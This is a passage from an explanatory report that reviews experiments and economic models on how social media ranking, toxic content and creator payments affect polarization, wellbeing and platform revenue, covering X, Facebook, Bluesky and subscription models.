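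The dispute is mostly about what people saw. It weakens the argument that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but it is not direct evidence that their attitudes would have changed if Meta had left the feed alone. The finding on attitudes covers three months of one election, when Meta was managing the feed with unusual care.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments may also have found no effect on attitudes because they took the ranking away from people who had used it for years. If the ranking had changed those people earlier, removing it for three months might not change them back.

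Gauthier and colleagues could test this because X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one. In July 2023, without X's cooperation, they recruited active American users and paid them to keep a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had previously used the reverse-chronological feed and about 3,750 the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting and stopping the ranked feed separately.

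| Outcome | After switching the algorithm on | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All attitudes to policy and current news combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
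| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 SD | +0.01 SD |

The first five changes in the middle column are statistically significant, but none of the changes in the last column are. About 25% of the people who switched the algorithm on agreed that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed with the reverse-chronological feed.

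The researchers trace the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. The ranking promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even a reverse-chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept the accounts they had followed while it was on, which may be why their opinions did not change.

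This makes the Meta results less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking had changed people before 2020. The people in the middle column were among the 24% of participants who had already chosen the reverse-chronological feed when the study started. That group was older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but could not rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

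The changes in opinion also had more to do with what X was promoting than with outrage itself. Opinions became more conservative because the extra political content was conservative, and the shift occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effect depends partly on the preferences of a platform's owner, though earlier research had found a tilt to the right in Twitter's ranking well before Elon Musk bought the company. On another platform, the same kind of ranking could move opinion to the left or not at all. The algorithm had no measurable effect on hostility between the parties, the outcome that critics mention most.

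### Hostile posts and feelings towards the other party

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things about a feed at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the number of politically hostile posts. They recruited 1,256 American X users in July and August 2024, a few months before the election.

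A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust of other people. The software counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. By this measure, about a tenth of the average participant's feed was initially hostile.

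After three days without changes, the software moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

- People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06.
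- People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79.

This is better evidence that hostile posts affect feelings than any from the experiments that switched off a whole algorithm. But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The two effects were also about equal, even though the software moved down about 85 hostile posts per person per day in one group and added only about 11 in the other. The added posts may have been more noticeable, or the match may be partly luck.

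In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. Among people shown more hostile posts, both ratings rose by similar amounts. When the researchers later asked about the whole week, they found no significant effect on emotions, so the changes in mood probably faded quickly.

In this study, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking system could therefore increase hostility just by favouring political posts, even if it didn't favour hostile language.

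### Toxic posts and mental health

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that hiding toxic posts and comments worsened users' mental health. They ran the same six-week experiment twice, during the 2024 election campaign and again between May and September 2025, with a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. For a random 60% of participants, the extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful.

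Half of the remaining participants had nothing hidden. For the other half, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random. This second comparison matters because hiding any posts might make people feel worse.

Participants answered standard anxiety and depression questionnaires before and after the intervention. Hiding toxic posts raised their combined symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and about one point on a 27-point depression scale. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. After twelve weeks, symptoms were still higher among participants who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds.

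Loneliness seems to be the main reason. It rose by 0.34 SD, more than any other possible cause the researchers measured. People can still learn what their friends are arguing about from a friend's rude post, and most of the toxic political posts that the extension hid came from the reader's own side. The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from personal acquaintances. It was 0.17 SD for heavy users of Facebook and 0.21 SD for heavy users of X, but close to zero for heavy users of Reddit, where people mostly gather around topics. Participants also compared themselves less favourably with other people, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

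The result deserves some caution. The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, because many didn't complete the second survey or left no record of activity. The researchers found no sign that hiding toxic posts caused people to drop out. The 12-percentage-point rise in the share of people with at least moderate symptoms is surprisingly large, since on a bell curve an even shift of 0.15 SD would move at most 6% of people over any one cutoff. Either the effect was concentrated among people who were already near the threshold, or chance inflated the figure. The loneliness result is based on even fewer people, because the researchers added that question partway through.

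Other experiments on wellbeing have had mixed results. Gauthier's team found that X's ranking had no effect on wellbeing. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors cite earlier research in which giving up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 improved people's wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and a similar experiment in 2020 that found an improvement of about 0.06. Time on a platform may therefore be bad for people on average for reasons other than toxic posts, such as comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

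The researchers say their findings don't mean moderation is futile. Hateful posts can harm people who never see them, and there is strong evidence that limiting their supply can reduce hate crimes. The researchers suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions.

### Bridging-based ranking and other alternatives

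Besides demoting hostile posts, a platform can promote posts that people on different sides appreciate, an approach known as bridging-based ranking. Suppose one post gets 90 approvals from liberals and 5 from conservatives, and another gets 40 from each. Ranking by total approvals puts the first post on top, 95 to 80. Bridging-based ranking puts the second higher because it is popular with both groups.

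Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues tested this in an experiment. They asked 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, to vote on 72 short posts about politics and society. They used the votes to build three-post feeds for another 1,000 people, who gave their opinions before and after reading. Feeds tailored to each reader's political side left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking did, yet readers called those feeds more insightful, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Bridging-based feeds increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. However, reading three posts in a laboratory exercise is very different from using a real feed.

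In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on real feeds. They chose three from a competition they held, added two of their own, and delivered all five through a browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, who each received either one of the new rankings or the platforms' usual ones.

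| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, personal attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
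| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. Taken together, the rankings reduced it by 0.027 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found. But that figure measures increased warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own.

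Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval is the closest to the bridging-based ranking that Burton tested, and it had no significant effect by itself. The two rankings with significant effects were one that also demoted hostile posts and one that added news. The study was too small to reliably distinguish the effects of the five rankings, so bridging may still work, but the field evidence for it is weaker than its popularity among researchers suggests.

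The effects on use were small and differed between platforms. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray's team doesn't know why use of X rose. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing even the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers. A platform might therefore be able to improve its feed for society at no commercial cost.

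Piccardi's experiment is less encouraging on that point. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported no significant change in engagement when the software demoted hostile posts. Science published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a year later. According to ScienceBlog, it found that people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see.

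The new rankings in the Challenge also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts contradicting people's beliefs can be unpleasant. These two rankings also added posts from strangers to the feed, sometimes in place of posts from accounts people followed. Add News reduced polarization the most, and users liked it least. Wellbeing didn't change measurably, and neither did people's knowledge of the news, even when the feed contained more of it.

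Brady's diversified extremity feed on Bluesky had less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight attributes this to limiting the loudest accounts without judging what they posted. But Northwestern University says the software also made toxic posts less likely to appear, so it isn't clear that limiting the loudest accounts alone would be enough.

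### Why small effects may or may not matter

A change of 0.027 SD is too small to notice in one person. On a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile. Across a population, it could still matter at the extremes. About 2.28% of people on a bell curve are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's polarization fell by 0.027 SD, that share would drop to 2.13%. Among 100 million users, about 140,000 fewer would be that hostile to the other party. This assumes that the most hostile people respond like everyone else, but they may well respond less.

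The effect sounds larger when compared with the long-term trend. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of the rise. This doesn't mean that ranking caused the rise, much of which happened before social media existed. One-off exercises, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out that the effects of these exercises wear off, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place for all its users indefinitely.

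It is also uncertain how much a one-degree change on the thermometer matters. Researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads to violence or to contempt for democratic rules, which is mostly why people worry about it. The Challenge found no significant change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for the other side, but it did find a small rise in trust in other people (1.7 points out of 100).

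### What short studies of individuals cannot detect

An average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people see little false or inflammatory content and that a narrow fringe sees most of it. If a feed badly affected one user in a thousand, Piccardi's experiment would have included about one such person, and the average would barely have moved. The same finding is also evidence against blaming ranking for society's divisions in general, because the fringe tends to seek this content out.

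The length of the experiments also limits what they can show. Six months is probably enough for people to get used to a new feed, since platforms' experience suggests that this takes about three, but it is too short to show the effects of ten years of engagement ranking or of growing up with it. None of these experiments was designed to study children. The three that used browser extensions, by Piccardi, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Stray and their colleagues, also changed feeds only on desktop computers. People do most of their scrolling on phones, so changing feeds on every device may have larger effects than those three measured.

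An experiment on individuals also doesn't change how the people around them post. Someone with a reverse-chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for an engagement-ranked one. If a platform changed the ranking for everybody, users who became less polarized might share fewer polarizing posts, so their friends would see fewer too. Stray's team therefore expects the full effect to be larger than the one they measured, but it could also be smaller. People who profit from attention would study the new ranking as they studied the old one, and some might learn to write hostile posts that a classifier rates as thoughtful.

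Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, which would let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. It could show how people respond to such rankings on their phones and over several years. But journalists, politicians and creators would have little reason to change what they post unless many people chose these feeds.

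## What platforms and creators earn from hostile content

A platform that shows fewer hostile posts may earn less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not settle this, since its rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. An earlier experiment measured the potential loss more directly by hiding toxic posts and counting the ads people saw.

### Hiding toxic posts in 2022

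Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, studied 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on desktop computers. They recruited the participants in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and asked them to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded their activity. For the next six, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies from about half of them, without telling them.

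The extension hid text if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten readers would call it toxic. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show people and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The table shows the changes relative to participants who had nothing hidden.

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | Not significant | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
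| Ads per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%), borderline | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Likes, posts and shares | −10%, borderline | Not significant | Slight rise, borderline |
| Toxicity of people's own posts | −30% | −25% | Not significant |

On Facebook, the number of ads people saw fell much more than the time they spent there, probably because Facebook places ads between posts and people scrolled through about a quarter fewer posts. The post count includes the hidden posts, so the drop isn't just a result of hiding them.

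The researchers estimated that Facebook and Twitter together lost $440 in revenue over the six weeks, at 2022 ad prices. Facebook showed 2.3 fewer ads per person per day, which at $6.72 per thousand ads is a loss of about 1.5 cents. If 100 million users responded the same way, Facebook would lose about $560 million a year. This figure is very rough because the participants were heavy desktop users, who may not resemble other people.

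The evidence is strongest for Facebook. Engagement fell less on Twitter, even though the posts people saw there were almost twice as toxic on average. With a more cautious calculation of the uncertainty, the fall across all three platforms was significant only at the 10% level, though Facebook's was still significant at 5%.

Hiding toxic posts may also cost a platform more than just no longer promoting them, since users' activity didn't measurably change when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions.

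Participants who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. They may have had fewer insults to answer. In a survey afterwards, they judged toxic statements much as the other participants did, which suggests that their standards hadn't changed. However, only about half of the participants answered the survey.

People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit. This nearly equals the drop in their time on Facebook and YouTube, so a platform that removes toxic posts may lose users' time to its competitors.

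### Curiosity about toxic posts

People may be better or worse off when their engagement falls. To find out which, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited another 4,120 Americans for what looked like a transcription job. Participants transcribed two practice posts, then named the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 more.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the second practice post: a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, the same sentence with "Mondays" as the target, a profane insult, or a polite version of that insult. Everyone could click to read three comments below the post, but they earned nothing for doing so.

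People were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments under a toxic post, an 18% increase over the average. The effect was 9.4 points for the hateful post and a statistically insignificant 2.8 points for the profane one.

People who saw the hateful post asked for 62 cents more to read more posts like it, compared with an average of $13.61. If people clicked because they valued such posts, they should have asked for less. They also rated the hateful post less entertaining than the sentence about Mondays, at 24 out of 100 against 35. Profanity did not change the payment people asked for, and they found the profane insult slightly more entertaining than the polite version.

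The 62-cent difference is weak evidence of harm, since it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded pilot-study participants. But the hateful post clearly drew more clicks, with no sign that people valued it more.

However, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues later found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health.

### What people get for posting outrage

Most people who post on social media earn no money from it, but they do get likes and shares. In 2021, William Brady, who later led the Bluesky experiment, and three co-authors published *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people who got likes and shares for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. Two experiments with a total of 240 participants supported this finding.

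In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and shares made less difference. People there seemed to follow what others around them were posting. Bluesky users who saw more outrage for eight weeks didn't post more of it themselves, perhaps partly because the researchers changed what they saw but not how other people responded to their posts.

Twitter did not pay users for reach when Brady collected those tweets, but X began doing so in July 2023. To qualify, a paying subscriber needed 500 verified followers and 5 million views in three months (Mercante, 2026, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*). People could meet these conditions by copying other people's posts or provoking anger.

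Roytburg (2026), in *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*, profiled Robby Lefkowitz, who runs an account called Murray Hill Guy. He started it in June 2024 and has since earned a little under $80,000 from X. He works on it for two or three hours a day and has typically earned between $3,000 and $10,000 a month. Companies also pay him for promotional posts, and one paid $1,500 for a single post.

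Many of his posts are about dating, and they often include screenshots of women's profiles and invite people to comment on their looks. He says he stands by about 80% of his posts and writes the rest to provoke people. In August 2026 he attached a stranger's photo to a dating story he had made up, and she replied by posting his real name and face. He has also been sued over the account. But he told Roytburg that "any engagement is good" for his income.

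One successful account can't show whether hostile posts pay better than friendly ones on average. Roytburg also describes creators who earn good money with less controversy. To find out, researchers would need X's payment records, matched to the posts that earned the money.

X closed the programme on 7 September 2026, after describing it as "misaligned". It had already been cutting payments to accounts that mostly collect other people's posts. Nikita Bier, then head of product, said these payments had fallen by about 80% during the year, according to Social Media Today. The site also reported that Elon Musk had cancelled an earlier change to the payments after some of his favourite users complained.

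The replacement pays for unique views in paying subscribers' main feeds, so one person who returns to an argument ten times should count only once. To join, an account needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 views by verified users in 90 days. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* rules out payment for copied posts, compilations that add little original material, and posts that fish for engagement or are "potentially harmful".

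These rules deal with copying much more clearly than with hostility. Someone can write an original insult, and a post can make people angry without asking them to reply. X approved Lefkowitz for the new programme on the first day. The effect will depend on how strictly X applies the rule on harmful posts.

Paying for views also encourages people to mass-produce posts with AI. If a post earns ten cents on average, hardly anyone would write one by hand, but software that published 1,000 a day would bring in $100 a day. X's new programme does not pay for automated content, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *X Is Turning Creator Monetization Into an Originality Test*. That rule will be harder to enforce as AI-written posts become harder to recognize.

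### Pressure from advertisers and users

Advertisers could make hostility unprofitable by paying more for ad space on a calmer platform. On the 2022 figures, Facebook would have had to earn about 37% more per ad to make up for showing 27% fewer ads. Twitter would have needed only about 6% more per ad.

Nobody has measured how much advertisers would pay to keep their ads away from hostile content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect it isn't much, based on what happened after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Many advertisers said they were worried about what their ads would appear beside, and the average price of a thousand ads fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but it rose to $2.23 by 2024.

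However, these prices are only for the ads that X sold. They don't reflect lost sales to advertisers that left, so revenue can stay low after the price recovers. Even if the drop was temporary, a year of prices more than 60% lower would be expensive for any platform.

X's reputation still seems to hurt its business. Media buyers and creators' agents told Mercante that its controversial feed makes it less valuable than other platforms to advertisers and creators. She interviewed only five people, but most of them said they hadn't been giving X much thought. X says it wants to attract more creators, which is one reason it changed the payments.

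Advertisers have less influence when a platform can keep their ads away from hostile posts without removing the posts, as X does. They may also not know what appears near their ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many advertisers were unaware that their ads appeared beside misinformation.

Users can also put pressure on a platform by leaving, but they may do so too slowly for a six-week experiment to detect. In a later study, some of the same researchers made Facebook ads less relevant to each user. They found no significant change in use after six weeks, but after 19 weeks people were spending 13% less time on Facebook. If hostile posts drive people away just as gradually, the 2022 experiment would have overestimated what Facebook earns from those posts. Scandals are even harder to include in such estimates because they can lead to lawsuits and new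 laws years after the posts that caused them.

### Whether subscriptions would help

People often suggest that platforms should charge users instead of selling ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, explain why this might work. Someone may dislike toxic posts but be unable to resist reading the comments and replying. The posts make the platform less valuable to that person but increase the time they spend on it.

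Take a user with these invented figures:

| | Calm feed | Hostile feed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per month | 10 | 12 |
| Ad revenue at $0.50 per hour | $5 | $6 |
| Most the user would pay per month | $8 | $6 |

A platform funded by ads earns a dollar more from the hostile feed than from the calm one. A subscription platform would choose the calm feed because it could charge two dollars more for that feed.

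In the model, subscriptions are sure to remove the incentive only if the platform has no network effects, meaning that people don't value it more when others use it. Social media has strong network effects. If hostile posts keep some people active, that may make the platform more valuable to everyone else, and a subscription company could charge for the added value.

Subscriptions may also affect whether a platform moderates at all. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (2022), by Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, models a platform that can remove extreme posts. In the model, a platform funded by ads is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, because it needs a large audience, but it removes less than a subscription platform that moderates.

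The bigger obstacle is that people are much more willing to put up with ads than to pay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* with 1,810 American Facebook users. About one in eight items in their feeds was an ad. A browser extension cut some users' share of ads by 82% for six weeks. Those users spent only about 6% more time on Facebook, an increase that was not statistically significant in the main analysis, and they wanted about as much money as before to give up Facebook for four weeks.

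The researchers then simulated a Facebook without ads that charged everyone the same fee. It made about as much profit as the existing one, but users were worse off overall, mainly because many would rather leave than pay. When people in the simulation could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% chose the fee, and very little else changed. Most users would still see ads, so the company would still have a reason to hold their attention.

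These results depend heavily on the assumption that people would pay only 5% as much to keep Facebook as they would accept to give it up. The researchers knew only the second amount. Under this assumption, someone who wanted $100 to leave for four weeks would pay $5 to stay. Earlier research had found a gap of about this size, but if people would pay more, subscriptions would be more profitable than in the simulation.

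More importantly, the simulation assumed that posts would be the same under either system, so it couldn't measure the main benefit that supporters of subscriptions expect, which is a better feed. The two studies are compatible, because subscriptions might weaken the incentive to show hostile posts and still be a bad deal for people who would rather see ads than pay.

### Whether platforms intend the outrage

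Critics sometimes say that platforms want people to be angry. A platform could also promote hostile posts unintentionally, if it tries to increase replies or time spent and those posts raise the numbers. The experiments on users can't distinguish between these explanations, because hostile posts would hold people's attention either way.

Internal records could show whether a company wanted outrage or produced it as a side effect of seeking engagement. Managers who wanted outrage might set a target for it, favour angry posts over equally engaging friendly ones, or reject a change that made the feed calmer without reducing engagement. If outrage was a side effect, the records would probably focus on replies, visits and time spent on the platform, and the amount of outrage would probably rise and fall as the company changed the ranking weights.

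Facebook seems more likely to have promoted hostile content as a side effect of seeking engagement than on purpose, at least at first. It gave "love" and "angry" reactions the same weight, which would have been an odd choice for a company that specifically wanted anger. Frances Haugen, who leaked the company's internal documents in 2021, also blamed the goal of increasing engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues quote her as saying that a company with that goal would keep "prioritizing polarizing, hateful content".

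A company is harder to excuse when it learns about a side effect and leaves it in place. Facebook kept giving weight to angry reactions after its data scientists had linked them to toxic posts, and Bier has said that X knew how angry replies affected people's feeds. Both cases suggest that the companies knowingly tolerated outrage, though neither proves that they wanted it.

A regulator might be able to act without proving intent. Rafael Jiménez-Durán, a researcher on the 2022 experiment, suggested in ProMarket that regulators monitor what ranking systems maximize and measure how well it matches users' long-term welfare. They could check what a system maximizes against the platform's code and weights, but its match with users' welfare would be much harder to measure.

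## Why users and competition do not correct the problem

Regulators would have little reason to monitor ranking systems if users and competitors already punished the harmful ones. The argument that they do starts from the fact that nobody has to use Instagram or TikTok, and joining a rival is free. If people disliked their feeds, they would leave, advertisers would follow them, and a platform with a better feed would grow as the old one shrank. On this view, people who keep scrolling must be getting something out of it, and a regulator who overrules them is putting someone else's taste above theirs.

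People seem to get a lot out of social media. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that individual platforms are worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to their American users. But the argument that users and competition will correct the problem makes four assumptions that don't hold for everyone: that a feed harms only people who can leave it, that they use it as much as they mean to, that they can tell a harmful feed from a harmless one, and that they can leave without losing touch with everyone who stays.

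### Harm to people outside the platform

People harmed by an externality cannot respond by cancelling a purchase, because they did not make one. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke drifts over a town that buys nothing from it, and a New Mexico judge has compared Meta with a polluting factory. A refugee endangered by Facebook posts is in the same position as the townspeople and may not have an account to close.

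Müller and Schwarz (2017), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, looked for this kind of harm in Germany in the mid-2010s. Anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees in places with higher social media use than otherwise similar places. Because the posts might only have reflected tensions that would have led to attacks anyway, the researchers also examined major Facebook and internet outages, which interrupt posting without removing those tensions. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, conclude that online hate both reflects existing tensions and affects what people do offline.

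*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines Germany's Network Enforcement Act, a 2017 law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. Posts became less hateful, and anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The effect is small, and both studies concern hateful posts in general, not the extra ones that engagement-based ranking promotes. But the market gives a platform little reason to prevent even a large harm of this kind, because its customers include the people who enjoy such posts but may not include the people attacked.

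### Self-control problems

Someone with a self-control problem plans to use an app less but does not follow through. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much this matters among about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could also use the app to set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. They got no reward for doing so, but 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could stop whenever they wanted.

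The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, so part of their earlier use was probably habit.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

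Participants also consistently underestimated their future use, so they were choosing apps based on forecasts that were too low. A competitor would struggle to profit from helping people stop, since it would show them fewer ads. Other companies do sell such help. Apps like One Sec and ScreenZen add a short pause before a tempting app opens. Phones have built-in limits too, but people can override most of them immediately.

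The 31% figure includes web browsing and dates from the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Overuse also does not mean that people would be better off without the apps. The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, less than half the lowest estimate of what a single platform is worth to them.

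### Risks that users cannot see

People can't leave a platform over a risk they don't know about. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had linked angry reactions to toxic posts, but the public learned of this only from the documents leaked in 2021. Users can also misjudge how a platform affects them. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse.

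Their own paper models competition between platforms when only some users take harm into account. It defines harmful content as content that holds people's attention but leaves them worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform has 100 users and earns $10 from each with a restrained feed or $15 with a harmful one, and that users who are aware of the harm leave if the feed is harmful. The restrained feed earns $1,000. If 20 users are aware, the harmful feed earns 80 × $15 = $1,200, so the platform chooses it. If 40 are aware, the harmful feed earns only $900. The restrained feed earns more only when more than a third of users are aware.

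The model has a dominant platform and a challenger. When few users are aware, the dominant platform keeps the unaware ones and shows them as much harmful content as it can. The aware users join the challenger, which only has to be slightly better than no platform at all to attract them. Users as a whole end up no better off than under a monopoly.

Helping the challenger can make things worse for users who stay on the dominant platform. If that platform was limiting harmful content to keep aware users, it will show more once they leave. Informing more users reduces harmful content on both platforms, but it can also strengthen the dominant one, which may then attract everyone by showing less harmful content. According to Banchio and colleagues, users can get a feed with no harmful content only if enough of them are aware and neither platform has a built-in advantage.

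### Collective traps

A well-informed person with perfect self-control may still use a platform because everyone else does. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "product market trap", in which people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer did not exist. The study tested for one among more than 1,000 American college students.

Students first named the payment they would need to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Some of the offers were real, so a student who exaggerated could lose a payment they would have accepted. Users asked for an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers said they would also ask the other participants at the same university to quit, the amounts fell to $39 and $37, because an app is less useful when fewer people use it.

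The last question was about switching the app off for all participants at the university, including the student answering. Users no longer wanted compensation. On average, they were willing to pay $24 to switch off TikTok and $6 to switch off Instagram. Combining the first and last answers gives the value of each situation to an average user, compared with nobody having the app:

| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
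|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone has it except the student | −$79 | −$53 |

A student deciding alone should stay on TikTok, since leaving would make them another $55 worse off. The usual way of valuing a platform counts that $55 as a benefit, although the student is only avoiding a loss that exists because other people use TikTok. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, raises this objection to previous estimates of what social media is worth. It also distinguishes a trap, in which many of the product's own users would be better off if it didn't exist, from an ordinary externality such as tobacco smoke, which mostly harms people who don't buy the product.

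Social pressure seems to be a large part of the explanation. Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. In the same study, only 5% of people wanted a world without map apps, which have little social side, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies can't explain much of the result.

The size of the trap is less certain. The researchers would switch off an app across a university only if two-thirds of its students took part, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely were even keener to be rid of the app, so doubt about the switch-off probably didn't create the result. But the numbers changed when users were asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the app. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would, although 60% put a negative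 value on it when money was involved. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% compared with 46%. Older adults may also feel less pressure than students do.

A trap gives companies a reason to make life worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. These restrictions may have other purposes, such as preventing automated copying, but they make it harder to keep up without an account.

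People can sometimes escape by leaving together. American parents who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed. Some members of Bursztyn's team founded a company, Nomo, that organizes group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in this solution. They say it is an open question whether many people will adopt such schemes.

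### Two platforms that both give up restraint

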